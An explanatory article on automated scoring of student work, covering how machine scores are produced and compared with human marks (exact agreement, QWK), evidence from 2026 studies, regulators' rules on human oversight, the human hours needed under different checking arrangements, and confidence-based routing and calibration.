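# Human checking and retraining of automated scoring systems

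## How automated scores are made, checked and compared with human scores

Automated scoring uses software to mark work that students produce in their own words, such as a one-sentence explanation in science, an essay or a worked solution in mathematics. One of the first programs, Project Essay Grade, dates from the 1960s and estimated marks from surface properties of the text such as its length. Testing companies have long used its successors on large tests, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers and exam bodies have also tried scoring with large language models, which are general-purpose text generators.

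A machine score is the mark an automated scoring system gives before any person changes it. Evaluators judge it against a reference score, the mark treated as correct, which usually comes from trained human raters. Operators who want to rely on machine scores commonly propose a loop in which people check some of the scores and their corrections are used to train the next version of the model.

### Trained engines and prompted language models

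A scoring engine is trained on answers that people have already marked. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) describe the usual procedure. The software first converts each answer into numerical features, such as counts of grammatical errors or measures of vocabulary. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of features that best predicts the human marks. In the simplest case, this is a weighted sum, and training means choosing the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the human marks overall. The weights then stay fixed, and the engine scores a new answer by extracting the same features and applying the weights to them.

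People have to choose which features of an answer the engine uses. In *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), written for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, Williamson notes that including an answer's length may bring machine scores closer to human ones, even though the exam isn't meant to measure length. Newer engines learn the features during training. Developers either train a neural network from scratch on marked answers or fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model its maker has already trained on a large amount of general text and adjusting it with marked answers. Even experts cannot then tell from inspecting the network why an answer got a 3 and not a 2.

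A prompted language model can score answers without a stock of marked ones. The operator writes an instruction, called a prompt, that contains the question, the rubric and the student's answer, and the model generates a score as text. A prompt without marked examples is "zero-shot", a prompt with one is "one-shot", and a prompt with two or three is "few-shot". Prompting does not change the model's parameters. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) at the American testing organisation ETS stress that a zero-shot score, unlike a trained engine's score, is not a prediction of a human mark, because nothing has tied the model to human marks for that task. Prompting is still appealing where marked answers are scarce. Exam boards in England, for example, rarely have marked answers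 to train on because they write new questions for each session and almost never try them out on students first.

Whether the same answer gets the same score twice depends on the kind of system, as Williamson's classification makes clear:

| Kind of system | Where human judgement enters | Same answer, same score? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based engine | Experts write the scoring rules | Yes |
| Feature-based engine | Human-scored answers; choice of features | Yes |
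| Neural network trained from scratch | Human-scored answers | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model | Human-scored answers used for fine-tuning | Not necessarily |
| Prompted language model | Rubric, prompt and any examples | Not necessarily |

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely option, so the score should never vary, but in practice it sometimes does. Casabianca and colleagues found that at zero temperature, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent but GPT-4 was not.

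Consistency between runs also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), marks on structured physics questions barely changed between runs at temperature zero, but only about 10% of essay marks were identical. Some models do not offer temperature zero. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), researchers graded the same homework from 23 students five times. With gpt-4.1, which allows temperature zero, exact match across runs was 65.2% and no student's total changed by more than one point. With gpt-5, which does not allow a temperature below 1, exact match was 13.0% and totals changed by up to five points.

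### The loop and the reasons for it

In order, the steps are these:

1. The system scores every answer, often attaching some statement of confidence.
2. The operator selects which answers go to a person and lets the machine score stand on the rest. This is routing, and the share of answers on which the machine score stands is the coverage. Routing by confidence presupposes calibration, a match between how confident the system is and how often it is right.
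3. A reviewer looks at each selected answer and keeps or changes the machine score. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.
4. For an audit sample, people score answers drawn at random without seeing the machine score. The draw includes answers the machine was sure of, since confident mistakes may never reach a reviewer.
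5. Developers retrain the model, which means updating its parameters with newly scored answers. An operator who merely prompts another company's model may be able to change only the prompt and the examples.
6. The operator releases the new version, ideally after testing it on answers that played no part in its training.
7. Students or schools appeal against scores they think wrong, and a person marks the work again.

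People check machine scores because the scores contain errors from the first day and because conditions change after launch. Williamson lists changes to the curriculum, the teaching, the design of the assessment and the students who take it, any of which can make old evidence of accuracy less relevant. Students who know that software will mark their work may also start writing to suit the software.

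The scorer itself can change, because the supplier of an online model can update it without notice. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), moving to a newer version of the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and the researchers lost access to one version mid-study because its provider had restricted it. An engine with fixed weights on the operator's own machines avoids this problem, but the students whose work it scores still change.

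### Exact agreement, mean difference and QWK

Three statistics do most of the work in comparing machine scores with human ones. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores are the same. The mean difference is the average machine score minus the average human score, so a positive value means that the machine is the more generous of the two. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement after a correction for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones:

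QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers with human score i and machine score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected in that cell if the two sets of scores kept their totals but were independent. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of answers. The weight w is 0 for a match, 1 for a gap of one point and 4 for a gap of two. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

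Take 100 answers scored from 0 to 2:

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The matches on the diagonal total 20 + 40 + 20 = 80, so exact agreement is 80%. Both averages are 1.0, so the mean difference is zero. The two scores differ by one point on 20 answers and never by two points, so the upper sum in QWK is 20. The lower sum uses the counts expected by chance, which are 25 × 50 / 100 = 12.5 answers in each of the four one-point cells and 25 × 25 / 100 = 6.25 in each of the two corner cells. The one-point cells contribute 4 × 12.5 = 50 and the corner cells, with a weight of 4, contribute 4 × 2 × 6.25 = 50, so the lower sum is 100. QWK is therefore 1 − 20/100 = 0.80.

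Both figures come to 80 only by coincidence in this table. Suppose the machine still matched the human on 80 answers (15, 50 and 15 down the diagonal), but the other 20 were all two-point errors, ten in each corner. Exact agreement would still be 80% and the mean difference still zero, but the upper sum would rise to 80 and QWK would fall to 0.20. If the machine instead gave every answer a 1, it would match the human on half the answers, and both its mean difference and its QWK would be zero.

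Real scores can also show low exact agreement but high quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human score exactly on only 53.9% of school mathematics assessments, mostly marked from 0 to 4. Its QWK was 0.808, so its misses must have been mostly small.

A percentage alone is therefore not enough to judge how well automated scores agree with human scores. New Zealand's qualifications authority puts the agreement between its AI marking and human markers at "80+%". A teachers' union paper repeats this figure in the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*. Without the spread of scores and the size of the disagreements, nobody can tell which of the two 80% tables above the result resembles more. No single value of QWK is good enough for every test either.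 Under the ETS guidelines that Williamson summarises, a testing programme should justify its own threshold based on the test's design and how the scores are used.

### Why agreement is not validity

A score is reliable if the same work would get the same score again, and valid if it measures what it should. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers would agree on the result, but they would learn very little from it about how well a child writes.

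Language models can score consistently without agreeing closely with human raters. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models agreed with themselves across repeated calls at a kappa (chance-corrected agreement, here without the quadratic weights) of 0.89 to 0.97, but with human raters at only 0.56 to 0.75. The gap was wider for the physics essays, where DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 between its own runs and about 0.1 with the human ranking. As *LLM Judges as Raters* puts it, "replication sharpens a biased number", because averaging several runs reduces the variation between them but not the bias they share.

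Agreement with human raters is therefore a better test than self-agreement, but it does not prove validity. An engine that scores largely by length will agree with human raters quite well if the longer essays in the sample also happen to be the better ones, and it will keep giving good marks when students learn to pad. Williamson gives the example of a network that bases its score on only the first half of an answer, which nobody could rule out from the scores alone. Drawing on earlier work on essay scoring, she explains that agreement alone supports the claim that the machine predicts human marks, but not that it does so by weighing the qualities in the rubric.

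Human scores have problems too. Casabianca and colleagues used essays from three testing programmes, each scored by two human raters, and the correlation between raters ranged from 0.70 on TOEFL to 0.94 on Praxis, a test for teachers. A machine is unlikely to agree with one rater much better than a second rater does. Raters also drift, meaning that they come to score work of the same quality differently over time, so testing programmes monitor them and have them rescore a fixed set of old answers.

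When two trained people give different scores, the difference mostly reflects their individual quirks, and another pair would differ elsewhere. The gap between machine and human scores contains those quirks and possibly also a systematic difference that affects the same kinds of student every time, so it should not be treated as the same noise. ETS's guidelines make this point, and I think it is reason enough on its own to look beyond the averages.

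### How accurate machine scores were in 2026

The most informative test on university essays comes from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, 125 psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked out of 100 in the ordinary way. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays at temperature zero. They tried 27 prompts for each model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about the usual spread of marks, and the instructions for arriving at a mark. They used a fifth of the essays to pick the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

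| University | Essays | Same degree band as examiners | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

If anything, these figures slightly overstate how well the machines performed, because the full set includes the essays the researchers used to choose the prompts. OpRaise judged the Cambridge QWK to be close to the level expected between two human markers, and the other two to be below that level.

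It is not clear why the universities differ so much. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades is the cause. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where every essay came from an invigilated exam, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all were coursework. This would explain the band figures, since a machine that gives middling marks will choose the right band more often when most essays are middling. It fits the QWK figures less well, because a narrow range normally makes it harder to put essays in the right order, yet agreement on the order was also best at Cambridge.

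All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, each model gave several points less than examiners did to an essay they had marked at 75, a clear first, and several points more to one they had marked at 50. The models' average marks matched the examiners' somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Some of this would happen with a second examiner too, because a 75 partly reflects the first examiner's generosity, and the next examiner will on average be less generous. But a second examiner would still spread the marks about as widely as the first, while the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82 on a measure where 1.0 means that the machine keeps the full spread of the human marks. Telling the models about the usual distribution and instructing them to avoid the bias did not eliminate it. The bias matters most at the boundaries between a first and an upper second and between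 a pass and a fail, where a few marks can change the result.

OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. The effects were small, but human markers showed almost none. This difference is a small example of the validity problem, and agreement statistics would not have revealed it.

When the researchers had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%, so inconsistency did not explain their disagreement with the examiners. The models also agreed with one another far better than with the examiners, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since both may err in the same direction.

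A smaller study of 50 bioscience essays had similar results. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that two versions of ChatGPT gave similar marks when they marked the same essay again with the same prompt, but their marks matched the human marks poorly, in one case differing by 40 out of 100. Cardiff University, where one of the researchers works, describes the same pattern of high marks being lowered and low marks raised.

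Essays are harder to score automatically than other responses. On the school mathematics assessments, GPT-5 matched the human score 83.9% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.951, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched it barely half the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human scores about as well as trained raters agree with each other on the Massachusetts state tests.

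## Deciding what people do in the process and how much work it takes

Machine scoring in 2026 still puts many essays in the wrong band, so an operator who uses it has to decide which mistakes people should look for. People who reread every answer can find a single wrong mark, while those who monitor the average for a whole exam can only notice broader changes, such as the software starting to mark everyone down. Williamson wants operators to state in advance who is accountable for the final mark and whether the human or machine score stands when the two differ, which the phrase "human in the loop" leaves unspecified.

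### Five ways to divide the work

One arrangement has a person confirm every machine score. The reviewer opens each answer with the score on the screen and keeps or changes it. A reviewer can catch any error this way, including errors in scores the software rated as high-confidence. But the arrangement is less safe than it sounds, because people who have already seen a score tend to stay close to it and so miss some errors. Williamson sees no efficiency gain, because somebody still reads everything. Reviewers do save time if they confirm scores faster than they could mark the answers, but a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on an answer that takes two minutes to mark probably hasn't marked it in full.

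In a second arrangement, a person marks the answer without seeing the machine score, software compares the two, and any gap above a set size sends the answer to a third judge. This catches large errors by either the person or the machine, including those of a tired examiner. It misses errors that both make and gaps just under the threshold. When the gap is too small to trigger a third marking, the operator can average or sum the two marks, or combine them in a weighted formula. Williamson describes both variants, which come from a 2012 framework by a different Williamson and colleagues. Averaging carries part of the machine's systematic error into the final mark. The language models in OpRaise's test scored essays several marks below the 75 that examiners had given them, and averaging would keep half of that shortfall without sending the essays to the third judge.

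Estonia already runs this arrangement with two people. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi et al., 2026) describes how two experts mark each upper-secondary essay blind and the student gets the mean of their marks. A gap of more than 30% triggers a third review, which happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. A handful went to a fourth reader. Nearly all the extra work therefore comes from having a second person read every essay, not from the third reviews.

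Even after two blind readings, a further reader would change some marks. Appeals raised the score in 51% of 69 cases in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024. Few students appeal, and they presumably choose which marks to appeal, so these rates can't be applied to other students. The successful appeals do show that a 30% threshold lets some questionable marks through.

As Estonia moves its exams onto computers, Karjus and colleagues propose using scores from language models in this system to support the assessors, who would remain responsible for the result. They had GPT and Gemini models score 1,545 essays from the 2024 trial exams, giving the models only the rubric and the essay. Two assessors had already marked each essay. The machine scores were about as close to the human ones as human raters are to each other, and tended to fall within the range of the human scores. Trial essays are an imperfect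 stand-in for the real exam, since some students wrote only a few words or handed in a poem. If a machine had replaced one of the two raters in 2024, it would have removed 7,672 of roughly 16,000 readings, provided that it disagreed with the remaining rater no more often than a second person would.

Routing saves more because reviewers read only part of the work. They can catch errors only in what reaches them, so a wrong score that the machine gave with high confidence goes to the student unless an audit happens to select it. Williamson also raises a fairness problem. Unless a question has a single objectively right answer, people and machines will in practice apply slightly different criteria, and the routing rule will determine which criteria each student is scored on. The operator also has to keep checking that the rule picks the answers that need review and doesn't send some groups of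 students to the machine more often than others.

The fourth arrangement uses the machine to check human marking. An examiner marks every answer, and the machine scores the same answers in the background. If the two scores differ widely, the answer goes to a second examiner or the first examiner gets more training. The machine score never counts towards the student's mark. This arrangement can expose slips, unusually harsh markers and examiners whose standard shifts during the marking period. A machine error usually leads only to an unnecessary second reading, so the operator can tolerate a much less accurate system here than in any arrangement where the machine score counts. The check misses errors on which the examiner and machine agree, and it doesn't reduce the number of first readings.

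Finally, people can monitor overall statistics, such as the average score, the spread and the apparent difficulty of each question, instead of checking individual answers. This will show a sudden shift after a software update or a question with odd scores, but it can miss individual errors that cancel out. In the earlier example with 20 two-point errors, the machine awarded exactly as many 0s, 1s and 2s as the human raters had, so those totals matched perfectly. A better statistic, such as the correlation between students' scores on that question and their scores on other questions, might have revealed a problem, but it wouldn't have identified the 20 students.

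### What regulators require

Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules call for human judgement in marking decisions, and that it was also taking a precautionary view of bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the underlying definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes software however accurate it becomes. The restriction doesn't cover older software that follows a marking scheme set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond it, because Ofqual doesn't count this as AI.

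Williamson's working paper of January 2026 keeps the prohibition and supports AI for quality assurance and for training markers. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) presents the paper as an overview meant to provoke debate, not a new rule. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, also told MPs that January that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking but wasn't ready to mark alone, because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Tes' *Exams* reported that the exam board AQA had already announced a trial of AI for checking marking, using GCSE and A-level data from summer 2024. When Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, it said its regulatory approach was unchanged, in a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial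 intelligence*.

In England, then, a machine may check an examiner's marking but not replace the examiner. Much of what lies between those two uses is unsettled. Williamson calls the amount and type of human involvement that would suffice "a key regulatory question" but doesn't answer it. In most places she rules out AI as the "sole" mechanism for deciding a mark, but in one place she rules it out as the "sole or primary" marker. The stricter wording seems to exclude even a process in which a person confirms every machine score, since the machine marks first and the person only reviews.

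Routing is even harder to classify. If nobody reads 60% of the answers, the machine is the only marker of those answers. But a student who sits a long paper will probably have some answers read by a person and some not. The machine counts as the sole marker of that student's work or not depending on whether the rule applies to each answer or to the final mark.

The same principle applies more loosely to coursework, where awarding bodies that let teachers mark with AI tools make the teacher responsible. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide for colleges and training centres, holds assessors fully accountable for the marks they give with AI help. In November 2026 the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, relaying the Mail on Sunday, reported that the Joint Council for Qualifications, the exam boards' shared body, had also allowed teachers to use chatbots when marking coursework so long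 as a person has final oversight. The director of innovation at St Paul's, a London girls' school, objects in Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026) that the guidance doesn't restrict which chatbots teachers use and that nobody has trained them to use one for marking. The complaint is fair, because "final oversight" could mean a careful second marking or a glance at a number, and the teacher's signature doesn't show which.

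The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide admission to education as high-risk. Providers and users of these systems have duties on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Karjus and colleagues conclude that a member state can't grade a high-stakes exam without meaningful human control, and that trained assessors must remain responsible for final scores and treat the machine's output as decision support. Under this interpretation, monitoring statistics alone is not enough, but it leaves open whether an assessor responsible for a score must also have read the answer.

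### Must somebody check every score?

In *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022), Schneider and colleagues argue that a person should verify automated scores. According to Williamson, they accept that this will make automated scoring significantly less efficient. They also want operators to test the software again on every exam, however well it did in development, because questions differ so much that accuracy on old ones is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. People would therefore have to mark a sample of answers to each new question before anyone relies on the software. Schneider and colleagues call this a "major hurdle" but still recommend it.

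Alternatively, people can monitor the scoring system as a whole. Williamson gives the example of the Duolingo English Test, whose technical manual describes experts monitoring the statistical properties of machine-scored questions, and asks how far this counts as human review. Commercial pressure favours lighter checking. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, agrees that human oversight is fundamental but doesn't accept it as a reason to avoid innovation. It points out that examiners also tire and drift. It cites a project in which machine marks matched benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses, and low-confidence responses were referred to people. The association doesn't name the project or say how far the machine's marks were from the benchmark on the other 9% or so.

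The two sides disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. An English-language test can give similar candidates the same kinds of task all year round. Its operator can study the scoring closely once and then watch for change, and Williamson thinks that effort is far more worthwhile there. In English exams, the questions are new each session, so last year's statistics describe questions that are no longer used. This makes Schneider and colleagues' demand for fresh human marking much more compelling.

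The value of checking every score depends on whether reviewers reread the work. If they mostly agree with the score on the screen, checking costs nearly as much as marking but is much less useful, and the money would be better spent on a smaller number of independent markings. If they do reread the work, checking every score is the only one of these options that protects individual students before results come out. Statistical monitoring protects students as a group, but a student with a wrong mark has to rely on an appeal. Bauckham warned MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

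### The hours for 10,000 answers

If a person needs two minutes to mark a short answer, marking 10,000 answers once takes about 333 hours.

Now suppose the operator accepts the machine score for 60% of answers and routes the rest to people. People mark those 4,000 answers, which takes 133 hours, and audit 5% of the 6,000 accepted answers, which is 300 answers and 10 hours. To train the model, two people each score another 500 answers, which adds 1,000 readings and 33 hours. The total is about 177 hours, a little over half the original figure. If the machine score is accepted for only 35% of answers, people mark 6,500 answers (217 hours) and audit 175 (6 hours). The training answers still take 33 hours, so the total is about 256 hours.

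In general, with coverage c written as a fraction:

Hours = 333 × (1 − c + 0.05c) + 33

Each extra ten percentage points of coverage saves about 32 hours. Below about 10.5% coverage, the loop takes more human time than marking everything by hand.

The same calculation works for the other arrangements. For the arrangement with a third judge, the table below uses Estonia's 2024 rate of third reviews, 8.5%. For a machine checking human marking, it uses an assumed rate of 5% of answers flagged. Neither rate comes from a trial of a machine in that role. Where people already read every answer, the table includes no extra work for training.

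| Arrangement | What people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| People mark everything once, no machine | 10,000 answers | 333 |
| Person confirms every machine score, 2 minutes each | 10,000 answers | 333 |
| The same, 1 minute each | 10,000 answers | 167 |
| Person and machine score independently | 10,000 answers and 850 third readings | 362 |
| Routing, 60% coverage | 4,000 routed, 300 audited, 1,000 training readings | 177 |
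| Routing, 35% coverage | 6,500 routed, 175 audited, 1,000 training readings | 256 |
| Machine checks human marking | 10,000 answers and 500 second readings | 350 |
| People watch statistics only | 1,000 training readings | 33, plus analysts' time |

The 362 hours may be more or less work than before, depending on how the exam used to be marked. If one person marked it, the work increases by 28 hours. For an exam like Estonia's, where two people read everything and a third resolves differences between their scores, the old process would take 695 hours on the same assumptions, and replacing one of the two readers with a machine nearly halves that.

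The routing figures also probably underestimate the work in a real operation. They assume that routed answers take as long to mark as any others, but a sensible routing rule selects the difficult ones. If the 4,000 routed answers take three minutes each while the average over all 10,000 remains two, the total at 60% coverage rises from 177 hours to 240, and the saving falls from 157 hours to 93.

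Williamson asks whether an unexplained wrong mark, found in an audit sample, would oblige the operator to have people re-mark everything. With 60% coverage, that would mean another 5,700 answers and 190 hours, bringing the total to about 367 hours. This is more time than marking by hand would have taken, and the extra work would come when results were due. If somebody can explain the error, re-marking only the affected answers may be enough, but language models are bad at supplying explanations.

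The amount of training work depends more on the number of questions than on the number of answers. The calculation above allows 500 training answers for the whole batch. If the 10,000 answers came from 20 questions and each question needed its own 500, people would have to score as many answers as the whole batch contains, twice each, before the system could be used. A prompted language model avoids most of this work, but people still have to check how well it scores each question.

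### Measured time and reported workload

Budgets like this rest on assumed times, but Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) timed assessors at the University of Newcastle in Australia for *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*. The assessors were marking portfolios that trainee teachers submit in their final year, with lesson plans, samples of pupils' work and written reflection. Six experienced teacher educators each assessed one portfolio without AI and then a different one with it. The tool, built on GPT-4, matched parts of the portfolio to the rubric, quoted the supporting passages, suggested scores and drafted feedback, and the assessors made the final decisions.

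They took 79 minutes on average without AI (range 32 to 175) and about 13 minutes with it (range about 8 to about 25). All six were at least 75% faster with AI.

We can't tell from this design how much of that huge difference the tool caused. Everyone did the unassisted portfolio first, so they had practised by the time they got the tool. The first portfolio was about literacy teaching in year 3 and the second about mathematics teaching in year 5, and nobody had rated which was harder. Assessors recorded their own times with a standard timer, but the times with AI are approximate, and their average is based on what the workshop's facilitators saw. One assessor's time of 175 minutes is odd, because the schedule allowed 90 for that task. Without that assessor, the averages are still about 60 minutes without the tool and 11 with it.

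Ersozlu and colleagues note that assessing one of these portfolios normally takes three to four hours. The assessors attributed their faster times with the tool to less writing, not less scrutiny. That may explain much of the difference, since the tool drafted the feedback and drafting is slow. But the procedure also asked assessors to reach their own judgement before looking at the tool's output, then to check that output against the portfolio, and eight minutes is very little time to do both with a document of this size. The feedback did get longer, from 47 words per teaching standard to 89, and covered an average of 6.8 of the seven standards, up from 5.3. However, the reported results don't compare the assessors' scores with a reference score under either condition, so they can't show whether the faster marking was as accurate.

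Assessors rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Average mental demand fell from 90 to 45, time pressure from 70 to 20 and frustration from 50 to 15. They clearly preferred working this way, which matters in a job done in large batches under deadlines, but their preference isn't evidence about quality. Several said they had to slow down at borderline decisions because a fluent draft could hide weak evidence.

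The workshop's 80% reduction is of limited use for the budget above. Assessing a portfolio means finding evidence across several documents and writing feedback on seven standards, and the Newcastle tool helped with both. When a short exam answer needs only a score, there is far less work to save. An operator who applied the 80% reduction to two-minute answers would be allowing reviewers 24 seconds for each.

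Budgets and time measurements can leave out work other than marking, such as getting the system to run properly. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six model configurations on 28 university mathematics exams, using commercial chatbots. Claude hit a usage limit partway through and had to be restarted. Gemini sometimes failed to find the file, and its faster version gave such poor results on the full set of exams that the researchers split the set into three. The models also marked too harshly in early runs, so the researchers wrote a second, more generous prompt. With that prompt, the models came closer to the instructors' marks on average, but the best of them still missed a student's exam total by an average of 8 points. Someone has to do this extra work, and a lecturer might well have marked the 28 exams by hand in less time.

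### Validation costs and the loss of marking expertise

Showing that a language model's score is good enough to count takes much longer than getting the score, which takes a few minutes. Williamson quotes Casabianca and colleagues at ETS, who call the validation work "time consuming and costly" and warn that an off-the-shelf model may be less cost-effective than its buyers hope. Evidence from one exam doesn't automatically carry over to another, so an operator with many small qualifications has to repeat the work. Automated scoring therefore favours large, repetitive tests. Some of the hours saved on marking also go into statistical work, done by fewer and probably more expensive people.

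Reducing the hours of human marking also reduces the number of people who know how to mark. Many of England's examiners are teachers who take on the work each summer and use what they learn about standards in their teaching. Williamson worries that replacing them would deprive schools of that knowledge and leave the exam system vulnerable when software fails in the middle of a marking season. An operator who needs 5,700 answers re-marked in a fortnight can't recruit examiners who stopped examining three years ago. Schools could offer marking practice as professional development instead, but she doubts it would last once nobody had to pay teachers to examine, because it would be easy to postpone, or to cut after the initial enthusiasm had passed.

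The loop depends on this expertise. People supply the reference scores, the audit and the training answers, and they can confidently overrule a machine only if they have marked enough ordinary work to know what a 3 looks like. Routing sends them the difficult cases and takes the ordinary ones away. In the Newcastle workshop, the less experienced assessors' feedback changed most when they had the tool, and they described its output as a template and a checklist. That may be a good way to support beginners, but it's less clear that it teaches them to tell when the template is wrong.

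Automated scoring can also stop standards from changing. Examiners' understanding of good work changes as subjects and teaching change, and they work it out partly by marking together. Williamson points out that a system trained to copy human marks applies examiners' judgement from one point in time to students in later years. As the system does more of the marking, fewer people are able to notice that the standard is out of date. An operator can reduce the risk by having people independently mark a fixed share of ordinary answers every year, whatever the machine's confidence. In the 10,000-answer example, marking another 500 of the accepted answers would take 17 hours.

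## Choosing which scores a person checks

Routing saves more hours when the operator accepts more machine scores, but students' results also depend on which scores are accepted. If the operator accepted 60% of the scores at random, those scores would be wrong about as often as the whole batch. Routing does better only if the software can identify which scores are more likely to be right.

Most routing relies on a confidence value for each machine score, a number that should be higher when the score is more likely to be right. The operator compares these values with reference scores on answers that people have already marked, then chooses a threshold. Machine scores with confidence values at or above the threshold stand, and people mark the other answers.

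### Four sources of confidence

One source of confidence estimates is the probabilities that a language model computes for the next token (a word or word fragment). When the model reaches the score, the software can read the probability of each permitted score and use the highest as the confidence. This takes almost no extra computation, but some suppliers of online models don't disclose the probabilities. The values also tend to be far too high. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) reports raw confidence near 0.99 even on wrong grades. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because the score is in effect already decided before the model generates it, so the probability mostly reflects how predictable the next token is.

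The operator can also ask for a confidence figure in the prompt. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 with each decision and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. This needs only one call to the model and works with any supplier. But the figure is generated text like the rest of the output, so a higher figure may not mean a more accurate decision, and somebody has to check whether it does.

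A third method has the model score the same answer several times, with some randomness, and measures how far the runs agree. If five runs give 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the most common score has a share of 0.6. It has the same share if the runs give 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so other measures also include less common scores. Entropy, which rises as the scores spread out, is 0.67 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, which makes the second more uncertain. The gap between the shares of the two most common scores is 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which makes the second less uncertain, because a larger gap means a clearer lead. None of these measures accounts for a 0 being further from a 2 than a 1 is.

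Finally, developers can train a separate model to predict whether the machine score is right. It learns from answers that have both a machine score and a human one, so people must mark some answers first. Its inputs can include the other confidence values, the length of the answer and its similarity to answers people have already marked. This method can pick up patterns of error that the scoring model's own output doesn't reveal.

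### Calibration and temperature scaling

In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the scores with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the marked answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its scores that were right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

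Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, and the other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. Before a model computes probabilities, it has a raw number for each grade, called a logit. Software divides every logit by the same positive number T before converting them into probabilities:

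P(grade g) = e^(z_g / T) / Σ_h e^(z_h / T)

In the formula, z_g is the logit for grade g, and the sum runs over all the grades. Developers try a range of values for T on human-marked answers and keep the one with the lowest ECE. Values above 1 spread the probability more evenly across the grades. The temperature setting that controls randomness uses the same formula, but here T affects only the reported confidence.

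For an answer with logits of 1, 2 and 4 for grades 0, 1 and 2, the results are:

| Grade | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Grade 2 ranks first at both values of T, because dividing by T never changes the order of the grades. But with a threshold of 0.7, the operator accepts the score when T = 1 and sends the answer to a person when T = 2.

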